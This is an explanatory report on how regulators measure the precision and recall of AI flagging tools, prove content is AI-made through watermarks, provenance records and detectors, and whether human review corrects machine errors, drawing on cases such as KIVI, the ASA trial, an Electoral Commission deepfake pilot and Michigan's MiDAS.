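The ASA concentrated on popular brands with links to youth culture, advertisers that had broken rules before, and relevant influencers, so these percentages do not describe the two industries as a whole. Picking likely offenders raises the share of checked ads that break the rules, and therefore the share of flags that are correct, but the regulator learns little about everyone else. Even within this group, 2.5% of the alcohol ads and 0.4% of the gambling ads received red ratings, so a flag on an alcohol ad was probably more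 likely to be right.

### KIVI's hit rate

In April 2024, Matthias Henke of Lower Saxony's media authority told a state parliament committee that KIVI had found 45,000 potential violations nationwide since about the middle of 2022, and that staff at the media authorities had assessed 10,000 of them as actual violations (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2024). He put the hit rate, or precision, at 22% to 25%, which means staff rejected at least three out of four flags.

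Half the flags for Holocaust denial were right, compared with about a quarter of those for pornography with real people. Henke did not explain the gap. One possible reason is that German law on the protection of minors prohibits distributing pornography without restricting access, so a picture classifier can correctly recognise pornography on a site that keeps children out and therefore breaks no rule. Holocaust denial is illegal in itself, and it may also use a smaller range of phrases.

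Christian Krebs, the authority's director, told the committee that advertising was not KIVI's strength. An influencer who praises a face cream must label the praise as advertising only if somebody paid for it. The payment usually doesn't appear in the post, so even a much better model might be unable to distinguish paid from unpaid praise using the post alone. The authority's own staff sometimes can't either, and have to question witnesses. Most of the authority's advertising cases came from complaints and tips.

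More recent totals for KIVI do not show how many flags were confirmed. Wagner (2026), in *Landesmedienanstalten durchsuchen Internet mit KI-Tool und leiten Ergebnisse an den Verfassungsschutz weiter*, a parliamentary question by an AfD member in North Rhine-Westphalia, reports about 130,840 potential violations since 2022. He took the figure second-hand from the news site Apollo News and attributed it to the media authorities' joint working group. It counts flags, but both critics and supporters could easily mistake it for a count of offences.

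If the hit rate from 2024 still held, about 29,000 to 33,000 of those flags would have been right and roughly 100,000 wrong. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since the authorities feed rejected flags back into KIVI to train it. The two totals imply that KIVI's output rose from about 2,100 flags a month before April 2024 to about 3,100 a month afterwards. More illegal content, wider coverage or a lower threshold could explain the rise, and the number of confirmed cases would help distinguish between them. Wagner asked the state government how many of the flags relating to North Rhine-Westphalia had proved unfounded.

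The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia says staff record in KIVI when they confirm a suspicion. The authorities should therefore be able to calculate the tool's precision for any month. Yet Berlin's government told the state parliament, in an answer dated January 30, 2026, that the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg kept no breakdown of confirmed cases. The obstacle seems to be a decision about record-keeping rather than a technical one.

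None of these figures measures recall, and KIVI has at least one very large gap. In 2024, Meta was blocking the tool on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, citing data protection. Krebs said that Meta installed a new block whenever the authorities got around the old one, and that the authorities could not win this technical race. KIVI could have a hit rate of 22% to 25% and still miss almost every violation on three of the largest social networks.

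### Ten deepfakes in three million posts

The Electoral Commission launched a pilot in April 2026, before the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. Its system searched for deepfakes (realistic audio or video made with AI) that misled voters about the electoral process or falsely depicted a candidate. A typical example would be a fake video of a candidate withdrawing from the race.

The commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, announced the results at a Conservative Party conference in October. *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the AI analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff reviewed the flagged posts and found ten "really quite misleading", which the commission referred to social media companies or the police.

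Ten out of 147 is about 7%. The other 137 may include deepfakes that were obvious jokes or harmless, so the system may have been much better at recognising deepfakes than this figure suggests. All the published precision figures depend on what staff counted as a correct flag.

| Exercise | Flags | Share judged right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA alcohol trial, early 2025 | About 390 (reconstructed) | About 40% | A possible breach, apparently including borderline cases |
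| KIVI, mid-2022 to April 2024 | 45,000 | 22% to 25% | Staff assessed the item as a violation |
| Electoral Commission pilot, May 2026 | 147 | About 7% | "Really quite misleading" |

The Electoral Commission's flags led to serious cases less often because serious cases were rare, not because its classifier was the worst. Even if all 137 rejected flags were plain errors, the classifier's false positive rate would be about 1 in 22,000, nearly 900 times lower than the rate in the reconstruction of the ASA trial.

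### Why the pilot can't show what it missed

The commission's system found ten seriously misleading posts. Recall was 83% if there were 12 such posts in the three million, and 10% if there were 100. Rangarajan would have announced the same three numbers in either case, because a count of flags doesn't include missed posts.

The ASA tested a sample of unflagged ads to look for missed breaches. This works fairly well for alcohol ads, where about 1 in 67 of the unflagged ads in the reconstruction is a missed breach, but hardly at all for content as rare as damaging deepfakes.

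Suppose the commission's staff drew 300,000 unflagged posts at random, a tenth of the total, and found no misleading deepfakes among them. If the system had missed 30 such posts, each would have had a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, and the chance that all 30 did so is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the "rule of three": when a random sample of *n* items contains no misses, the miss rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With 300,000 posts the limit is 1 in 100,000, which still allows for 30 missed posts in three million. The system found ten deepfakes, so 30 missed posts would mean a recall of only 25%. Checking the sample at one post a minute would take 5,000 hours.

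Sample size matters for the ASA's recall estimate too. The regulator did not publish how many unflagged ads it tested, so readers can't tell how precise "approximately 65%" is. If it tested 200 and found three misses, about what the reconstruction predicts, recall could plausibly be between 39% and 90%. If it tested 1,000 and found 15, the range would narrow to 53% to 77%.

A regulator could also estimate recall by mixing its own unpublished deepfakes into the posts that the system analyses and counting how many the system flags. This is cheap, but the result holds only for fakes that resemble the ones in the test.

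A regulator could also compare its flags with an independent source such as complaints. If the public reported 20 misleading videos and the system had already flagged 15 of them, recall for that kind of video would be about 75%. The ASA, which still receives tens of thousands of complaints a year, could try this. But people report some things and not others. According to the minutes of the Niedersächsischer Landtag, Krebs told the committee in Lower Saxony that followers often knowingly keep quiet about hidden advertising because they don't want to harm a favourite influencer. If the model also tends to miss such posts, the comparison will overestimate its recall.

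Where breaches are common, inspecting ordinary firms gives a better idea of the total. The European Commission and national consumer authorities found that 97% of the influencers they examined published commercial content, but only 20% systematically labelled it as advertising. Lower Saxony's authority handled fewer than 360 cases in 2023, most of them about missing legal notices on websites rather than advertising. The inspection covered the whole EU, so these figures can't be used to calculate recall for Lower Saxony. But KIVI, complaints and tips together were almost certainly catching only a small part of the hidden advertising there.

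The commission wants to alert candidates within three hours of a deepfake's appearance, because Rangarajan thinks that is how long it takes to go viral. A correct flag after ten hours would count as a miss by that standard, and Ball gives no figures for how quickly the pilot found its ten posts. In Ireland in 2025, a fake video showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race and urged her supporters not to vote. When one missed video could matter that much, 147 flags suggest a cautious threshold. The commission could probably have handled ten times as many, though nobody knows whether they would have included any additional serious cases.

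### Languages and small firms

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. The Berlin authority has given no error rates for any language, including Arabic and English, which KIVI's developer recently worked on. Differences between languages are a particular concern because the authorities search by keyword. If few of their more than 1,200 keywords are in Turkish, for example, KIVI will find few Turkish posts to analyse. It could then miss nearly all the Turkish posts it should flag, even if its precision in Turkish was high.

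The ASA doesn't break down its figures by size of advertiser, but it did notice that ads likely to appeal to children came from smaller brands and venues. A noticeable proportion of the ads that failed to state a drink's strength came from smaller or newer advertisers, who may not have known about the rule. Both large and small brands made claims about calories or sugar.

Those are differences in how often firms break the rules, and they would affect the flags even if the model treated every firm alike. Where breaches are more common, a larger share of flags will be right. A fair comparison would use the false positive rate, which would show whether a compliant ad from a small brewery is more likely to be flagged than one from a multinational. It might be, if small firms use more cartoons and the model flags cartoons too readily.

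The ASA could check this with data it already has, since its specialists reviewed every flagged ad. Differences in recall would be harder to detect. If the ASA had sampled 500 unflagged ads from large advertisers and 500 from small ones and found 15 missed breaches, a ten-to-five split between the groups would be weak evidence of unequal treatment. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time if there were no real difference between the groups.

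## Can a regulator tell whether content was made by AI?

A regulator can sometimes prove that AI made a picture, video or text, if the generator marked its output and the mark is still there, but it can rarely prove that AI did not make something. Without a mark, it has to rely on software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. When people made most of the content being checked, many of the items the software flags as AI-made will be human work.

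To enforce most advertising rules, a regulator doesn't need to know whether AI made an ad. The slogan "Gentle on the Waistline" for an alcoholic drink is equally doubtful whether a chatbot or a copywriter wrote it. But some governments now require firms to label content made with AI. A missing label breaks those rules only if AI made the content, so regulators need evidence of where the content came from.

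### What firms must label

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that supply AI systems ("providers") must mark their systems' output in a form that software can read and offer a way to detect the marks. Companies that use AI systems in their business ("deployers") must visibly or audibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

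EU legislators delayed only the marking and detection duty, and only for systems on the market before August 2, in an amending regulation that Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* dates to July 27. Providers of those systems had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Advertisers got no grace period for labelling deepfakes, but they don't have to label those they generated before August 2. An authority may therefore need to prove both that an ad was made with AI and when.

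Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). National authorities handle most enforcement. Poland's AI office, the first of its kind in the EU, began work on October 28, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

"Deepfake" here means AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful, even if the advertiser didn't intend to deceive anyone. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI-generated picture in an ad counts as a deepfake if it makes a product look better than it is. So does an AI-generated celebrity promoting something. A video ad of mice arguing about cheese does not count,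 nor does an ad showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car.

A detector could therefore correctly flag the landscape as AI-made even though the advertiser had broken no rule. It also can't identify who is responsible. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an ad from an agency is not a deployer if it has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI.

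New York's law is narrower. Since June 9, 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which are certain digitally created images of people (Cooley, *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements*, 2026). The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Audio-only ads are exempt, as are ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words (Hunton, *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”*).

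New York's duty to disclose a synthetic performer applies only if the advertiser has "actual knowledge" of it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. A detector might show that a face is artificial, but an email or an invoice would be better evidence of what the advertiser knew. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the law also leaves open whether each ad, each placement or each day counts as a separate violation, so the total penalty for an unlabelled campaign of 1,000 ads is unclear.

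China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, have online platforms grade content by the evidence for its origin. If the content's metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture or text) contains an AI label, the platform treats it as confirmed AI-generated. If the metadata has no such label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata label or user declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as "suspected", according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*.

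China's internet regulator chose not to make detection mandatory, partly to keep platforms' costs manageable. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* describes a system that combines users' declarations with whatever AI-generated content the platforms can identify.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator, or software attached to it, puts into the content itself. In a picture, it can be tiny changes to the colours of many pixels. People can't see the changes, but a detector built for that pattern can find it, often even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture.

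A watermark in text has to influence the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. In one well-known method, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words) before it writes each one, and then favours the green ones. The division changes from token to token, so readers don't notice the preference. A detector with the key counts the green tokens to check for the watermark.

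Suppose that human text is 50% green by chance and that the watermark raises the share to 60%, a figure invented for illustration. A human text of 1,000 tokens will have about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A watermarked text of the same length will have about 600, which is more than six standard deviations higher. If the detector flags any text whose green count is more than four standard deviations above 500, it will wrongly flag about 1 human text in 30,000 and catch about 99% of the watermarked ones.

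For a text of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, the same standard of proof requires at least 129 green tokens. Watermarked text of that length will have about 120 on average, so the detector will catch only about 11% of such texts, and much advertising copy is even shorter.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary code that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Signatories don't have to watermark very short text, but they must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They may restrict use of the detector to verified experts, including regulators, because its results can mislead. The code had 266 signatories by November 18, 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the European Commission (2026). Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*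 that Anthropic had set out in August how it would mark Claude's text.

A watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's system generated or altered the content. It doesn't show that the alteration was significant enough to require a label, because the system may also mark small retouches, which the law doesn't require it to do. Someone could also copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make a competitor's ad look artificial, and the code requires signatories to test their marks against both copying and removal.

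A detector usually recognises only its own company's watermarks. In November 2026 TikTok launched a free tool that checks files for watermarks and metadata from the apps of its parent company, ByteDance. TikTok warns that the tool can't identify anything else (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). A file with no match could therefore come from a camera or a competitor's generator.

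For now, a regulator has to try the detectors one after another. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to provide a way to direct a file to the right detector, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry. Google has also been working with other AI companies, including OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA, on transparency across platforms, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026). If many companies shared one watermark, regulators would have fewer detectors to run.

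Errors also add up when a regulator runs many detectors. If each of 20 detectors falsely detected a watermark in 1 out of 100,000 files, running all of them on a million human-made pictures would produce about 200 false matches. Cost should be less of an obstacle, because signatories must give regulators free, unlimited access. On request, they must also supply the result as a digitally signed record that identifies the file, the detector and the time, which a regulator could keep as evidence.

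### Signed provenance records

A generator can also attach a signed statement to the file. The most prominent standard for this is C2PA, named after the industry coalition behind it. The software records in the metadata that AI generated the picture and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recalculate the hash to see whether the picture has changed.

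A valid record proves that whoever held the key made this statement about this exact file. It can also include a trustworthy timestamp, which would help an authority decide whether an ad dates from before August 2. A watermark may not contain a date. Some cameras can also sign their photographs, which gives advertisers one of the few ways to offer positive evidence that a picture is real.

The signature doesn't guarantee that the statement is true. A person could use a signing camera to photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and the record would correctly state that the camera took the photograph.

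A signed record is easy to delete because it is stored alongside the picture, not in it. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and platforms may discard it when they process an upload. The code only encourages platforms to preserve these records, so it requires signatories to use both a signed record and a watermark for most pictures, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so only a watermark can remain once someone pastes AI-written copy into an ad.

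### When there is no mark

An unmarked file may come from a camera. It may also come from a generator that doesn't mark its output, or from one that an advertiser runs on its own computer with the watermark switched off. The file may have been generated before the rules applied, or somebody may have removed the mark.

Suppose that AI made 100 out of 1,000 ads and that half of those still carry a detectable mark. Of the 950 unmarked ads, 50 are AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the probability that AI made a given ad from 10% to about 5%, which does not come close to proving that a person made it. The probability is likely higher for the unmarked ads that matter most, because advertisers who want to hide their use of AI have the strongest reason to remove the mark.

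### Detectors that guess from the content

A statistical detector is a classifier trained on human-made and AI-made examples. It looks for differences such as unnatural textures in a picture or unusually predictable words in a text. A regulator can use one without the AI developer's cooperation.

Engineers can calculate how often human content would match a watermark by chance, but they have to measure a statistical detector's error rates on samples, and the results hold only for similar content. A new generator may not leave the traces that the detector learned to recognise. Compression can erase fine details that reveal an AI-made picture, and heavy editing can make a real photograph look artificial. A regulator collecting ads from social media will face all of these problems, because platforms compress what they publish and advertisers edit nearly everything.

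In June 2026, the code said such detectors, which it calls forensic, were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. Signatories may offer them as an extra, for instance to find content whose marks someone has removed, and may let only experts use them.

British experience provides little evidence of how accurately regulators can detect AI content. When the Electoral Commission announced the results of its deepfake pilot, it did not say how many of the flagged posts were actually AI-generated.

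#### The Workado case

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused a company called Workado of exaggerating the accuracy of its AI-content detector. Workado had advertised that the tool could tell human-written text from AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, no better than chance.

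The FTC alleged that the model behind Workado's AI detector was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. An advertising regulator could easily make the same mistake by buying a detector that had done well on student essays.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the 53% as the detector's accuracy on non-academic text that AI had generated. If the test included only AI-generated text, 53% is the detector's recall, the share of AI-generated text it caught, and the comparison with a coin toss is fair only if it also flagged about half of all human text. If it flagged 1% of human text, it would still miss a lot of AI-generated text, but its flags would be useful evidence. Neither the press release nor the analysis gives the false positive rate. The 98% claim fails whether the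 53% is recall or overall accuracy.

The FTC approved the final order 3–0. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues* dates it to August 28, 2025. The FTC says Workado may no longer make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and that it must keep that evidence. A regulator buying a detector could reasonably ask every vendor for the same kind of evidence, especially results on compressed ads.

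### Who gets accused

Suppose a regulator runs a statistical detector on 100,000 unmarked ads, 5,000 of them made by AI. The detector catches 90% of the AI-made ads. It rarely misclassifies ordinary photographs but often misclassifies heavily retouched ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Ads | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 |
| Human-made, heavily retouched | 20,000 | 15% | 3,000 |
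| Other human-made | 75,000 | 2% | 1,500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 |

Half of the 9,000 flags are wrong, and two-thirds of those errors fall on heavily retouched ads, which make up a fifth of human-made ads. A cosmetics company that pays photographers and retouchers could be wrongly flagged repeatedly, while a plumber who advertises with a snapshot of a van would rarely be flagged.

These mistakes are also harder to correct than most. A specialist can check a flagged alcohol ad by comparing its words with the advertising code, but may be no better than the software at judging whether the person in a flagged photograph exists. The regulator would have to ask the advertiser for original camera files, earlier drafts or the contract with the person pictured. Authorities in the EU can request information from advertisers about how they label content. A large agency will probably have the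 files and paperwork to support its case, but a café owner who took a picture on an old phone may not.

In China, a wrong guess that content is AI-generated can be shown to the public before anyone asks for evidence. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require a platform that detects traces of AI to put a conspicuous notice near the content, telling users that it is suspected of being synthetic. Such a notice on a genuine photograph in an advertisement would damage the advertiser's credibility even without a penalty.

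### How many ads lack a label?

In October 2026, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, published a study of 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads. Its own detector flagged 3,379 of them, or 8.9%, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of those came from ads whose text mentioned AI (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Resemble collected the ads in September, when the EU and New York rules already applied.

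The figure of 3,377 breaches depends on the detector's accuracy. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-made files. If it also wrongly flags 1% of human-made files, about 340 of the 3,379 flags would be wrong. If it wrongly flags 5%, about 1,800 would be wrong, which is more than half. If it wrongly flags 8.9%, the study would have reported the same headline figure even if AI had made none of the files.

Resemble calls every rate in its report "a floor", because it checked most of the ads for artificial images but not for artificial voices. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, where it did check the sound, it caught 62 of the 142 files it flagged by their audio alone. The detector probably missed some AI-made ads in the main collection, but the rate is a floor only if it missed more files than it wrongly flagged.

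Even correctly flagged files may not break the rules. Of the flagged files that Resemble labelled, it classed 70% as photorealistic, and some of the rest may be as obviously unreal as the cheese-loving mice. Advertisers may have generated some of the files before August 2. Some ads may also have carried a disclosure in the picture or video rather than in the text. Resemble couldn't establish where most of the ads had run, so many may not have reached anyone in New York or the EU.

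The company also checked 971 files for provenance records and found none. The advertisers may have used tools that don't create such records, or software may have removed the records before the files reached Meta's public archive. An authority that relied on the archive's copies would have had no signed records to check.

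## Does human review correct the errors?

Human review corrects some of the model's errors. Staff can reject wrong flags, although experiments on similar work suggest that people fail to correct some of a machine's mistakes. If the model misses a breach and staff never see it, the error remains.

Regulators cite human review when they defend their systems. The ASA promises that "important decisions remain in the hands of experienced specialists". Thuringia's government gave its state parliament a similar assurance about KIVI, and Electoral Commission staff reviewed the posts that the deepfake pilot flagged. Four British regulators, including the Competition and Markets Authority and the media regulator Ofcom, were more cautious in DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022). They wrote, about algorithms in general, that a human in the loop "is not a foolproof safeguard against harms".

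### What reviewers never see

If the ASA's specialists had reviewed the flags in the alcohol trial without error, they would have rejected every wrong flag, but the 84 possible breaches that the model missed in the reconstruction above would have stayed online. Precision would have risen to 100%, but recall would have stayed at the model's 65%. If the specialists had wrongly cleared one in ten of the real breaches that the model flagged, the recall of the whole process would have dropped to 0.65 × 0.9, or about 59%.

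Reviewing flags also takes time. The model in the reconstruction flagged 6.5% of the ads. If a model flagged the same share of the 60 million ads that the ASA's system processed in 2025, staff would have 3.9 million flags to review. At five minutes each, that would take 325,000 hours a year, or about 200 full-time reviewers.

The ASA avoids this by first filtering the ads by topic. If it had ten full-time reviewers (a hypothetical number), they could check about 192,000 flags a year, enough to cover roughly 3 million ads. The filter would have to set aside the other 95% of ads. An alcohol ad that the filter mistakes for a restaurant ad never reaches a reviewer, and neither does one that the classifier wrongly passes, but the ASA's error estimates from the alcohol trial cover only the classifier's mistakes.

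A regulator could also save time by letting software decide the ads it is confident about and sending staff the rest. This works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, the ads sent to staff will contain no more errors than a random sample would. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that all of them were overconfident, and that human review helped some far more than others.

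### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI tools that look for security flaws in software, reports that researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something the machine didn't point out. An ASA specialist could make both errors on one ad by agreeing with the model when it wrongly flags the slogan as a health claim, and by failing to notice that the man holding the glass looks 19, which the model didn't flag.

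According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Results from other workplaces are therefore only a rough guide to advertising or media regulation.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest recent experiments. In it, 125 Los Angeles caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps were given 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 also saw suggested answers from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance at between 53% and 100%. Those with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 27 percentage points higher than those who worked alone.

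Wrong suggestions, though, cut accuracy by 18 points from a baseline of 38% on the questions researchers used to test their effect. On the easiest of those questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so many people abandoned an answer they would have got right alone. The caseworkers had almost no idea how good their chatbot was, as the correlation between its real accuracy and their estimate was 0.04. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and they agreed with good chatbots no more often than with bad ones.

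If most of a classifier's flags were wrong, reviewers who accepted 70% of them regardless of quality would mostly be confirming errors. The ASA's specialists don't do this, since they rejected about 60% of the flags in the alcohol trial. They also know their code well, whereas the caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes. But the ASA's precision figure depends on the specialists being right. Suppose only 30 of every 100 flags were sound, and reviewers confirmed all of those plus 10 of the 70 bad ones. The ASA would report a precision of 40% when the true figure was 30%.

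#### When the machine gives reasons

The ASA's model explains each flag, which saves specialists time but also gives them an interpretation of the ad before they have formed their own. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion anchoring. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and they help only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone.

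A specialist can check in seconds whether an alcohol ad leaves out the drink's strength. But if the model flags an ad on the grounds that a cartoon will appeal to children, the specialist still has to do nearly all the judging, after reading a fluent argument for one side.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide among 2,784 online workers who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which figures counted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

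The researchers also required half of the workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those workers made fewer corrections, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. At a regulator, however, agreeing with the AI usually takes more work than rejecting its flag, because a confirmed flag means contacting the advertiser or opening a case, while a rejected one needs no further action. Overworked reviewers might therefore dismiss correct flags more readily than they accept wrong ones. That would spare compliant firms but lower recall, and the regulator would notice only if it rechecked the dismissed flags.

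Review may also fail to correct unfair patterns. In a European Commission experiment, bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany made lending and hiring decisions with advice from an AI. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). If a classifier flagged small breweries too readily, the specialists might not correct the bias.

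#### Where people improved on the machine

Some reviewers do better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on judges and AI, describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have been better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges also used extra information, but they were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. An ASA specialist has useful extra information if they remember that an advertiser previously promised to drop a claim.

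Staff opinion of a tool is a poor guide to whether it helps. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that drafted follow-up questions for officials deciding unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials rated it highly, and its questions were better than those in old case files. Yet in a randomised trial on real past cases, officials who used it worked no better or faster than colleagues without it. The state would have concluded that the tool was a success if it had relied on a staff survey and a comparison with previous years.

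### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in 2013, a system that compared what people reported when claiming benefits with what their employers reported. When the two didn't match, the system could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any human involvement. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

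MiDAS assessed individuals rather than firms, and the consequences were far worse than a letter about an ad. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes garnished wages, repossessed cars, lost homes and bankruptcies.

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a first, partial review of about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then re-examined 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

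| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

According to the agency, most claimants whose decisions were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The agency didn't assign cases at random, so the investigators may have halved the error rate, or they may have received stronger cases. Nearly 10,000 findings that they had handled still turned out to be unsound. About halfway through rechecking these cases, the agency explained in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that in 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.

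Human review is weak against errors in the data or the rules, because the reviewer works from the same file and the same rules as the machine. For example, someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would have average wages of $500 a week over the 13 weeks. The claimant would therefore appear to have worked and hidden the income while collecting benefits, and an investigator who accepted the average would have agreed with the computer. Federal officials later barred this averaging. MiDAS also had faults in how it imported data, so it often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

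The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. A new state law required a person to verify every fraud finding, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Yet 44% of the earlier findings that had gone to a person had also failed. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in a class action begun almost nine years earlier.

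### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that, because the policies promise a safeguard that doesn't work, they make it easier to adopt flawed algorithms. An agency can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing to the reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

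Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

His argument applies more strongly to the Berlin media authority than to the ASA. The Berlin authority stresses that people make the decisions but keeps no breakdown of how many flags they confirm. The ASA published estimates of its model's errors, including the large share of flags that staff rejected, so the public doesn't have to take its review on trust.

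Some critics of human oversight want to test it rather than abandon it. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that British child welfare experts corrected bad algorithmic advice, but that participants in the writers' own experiment did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, concludes that nobody should rely on oversight where tests show it failing. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, though it leaves out his requirement for public approval.

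Lawyers reply that accuracy isn't the only purpose of review. *Better together* cites rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice linked human intervention to fairness. A brewery may reasonably want a person to consider its explanation even if the outcome stays the same. But that person's review is worth little if they always agree with the classifier, so the fairness argument also depends on how reviewers behave.

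*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Regulators could use either to test their own human review, but a checklist is the more superficial test, and Michigan's investigators would have passed one.

### Making review testable

As a test, a regulator can have a second specialist judge some of the ads without seeing the model's reason or the first specialist's verdict. If the second verdicts are much more lenient, the model's reasons are probably swaying reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends that reviewers routinely record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. According to the research in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on the machine's judgement when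 they commit to their own first.

The regulator has to mix unflagged ads into the review pile, because if the model flagged every ad in it, reviewers can guess why each one is there even when they aren't told. A blind check of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ads would take one specialist about 17 hours at five minutes per ad, which is feasible even for a small regulator. If a second specialist reviewed the same ads, the check would also show how often the two disagree, and therefore how many of the model's apparent errors are matters of opinion.

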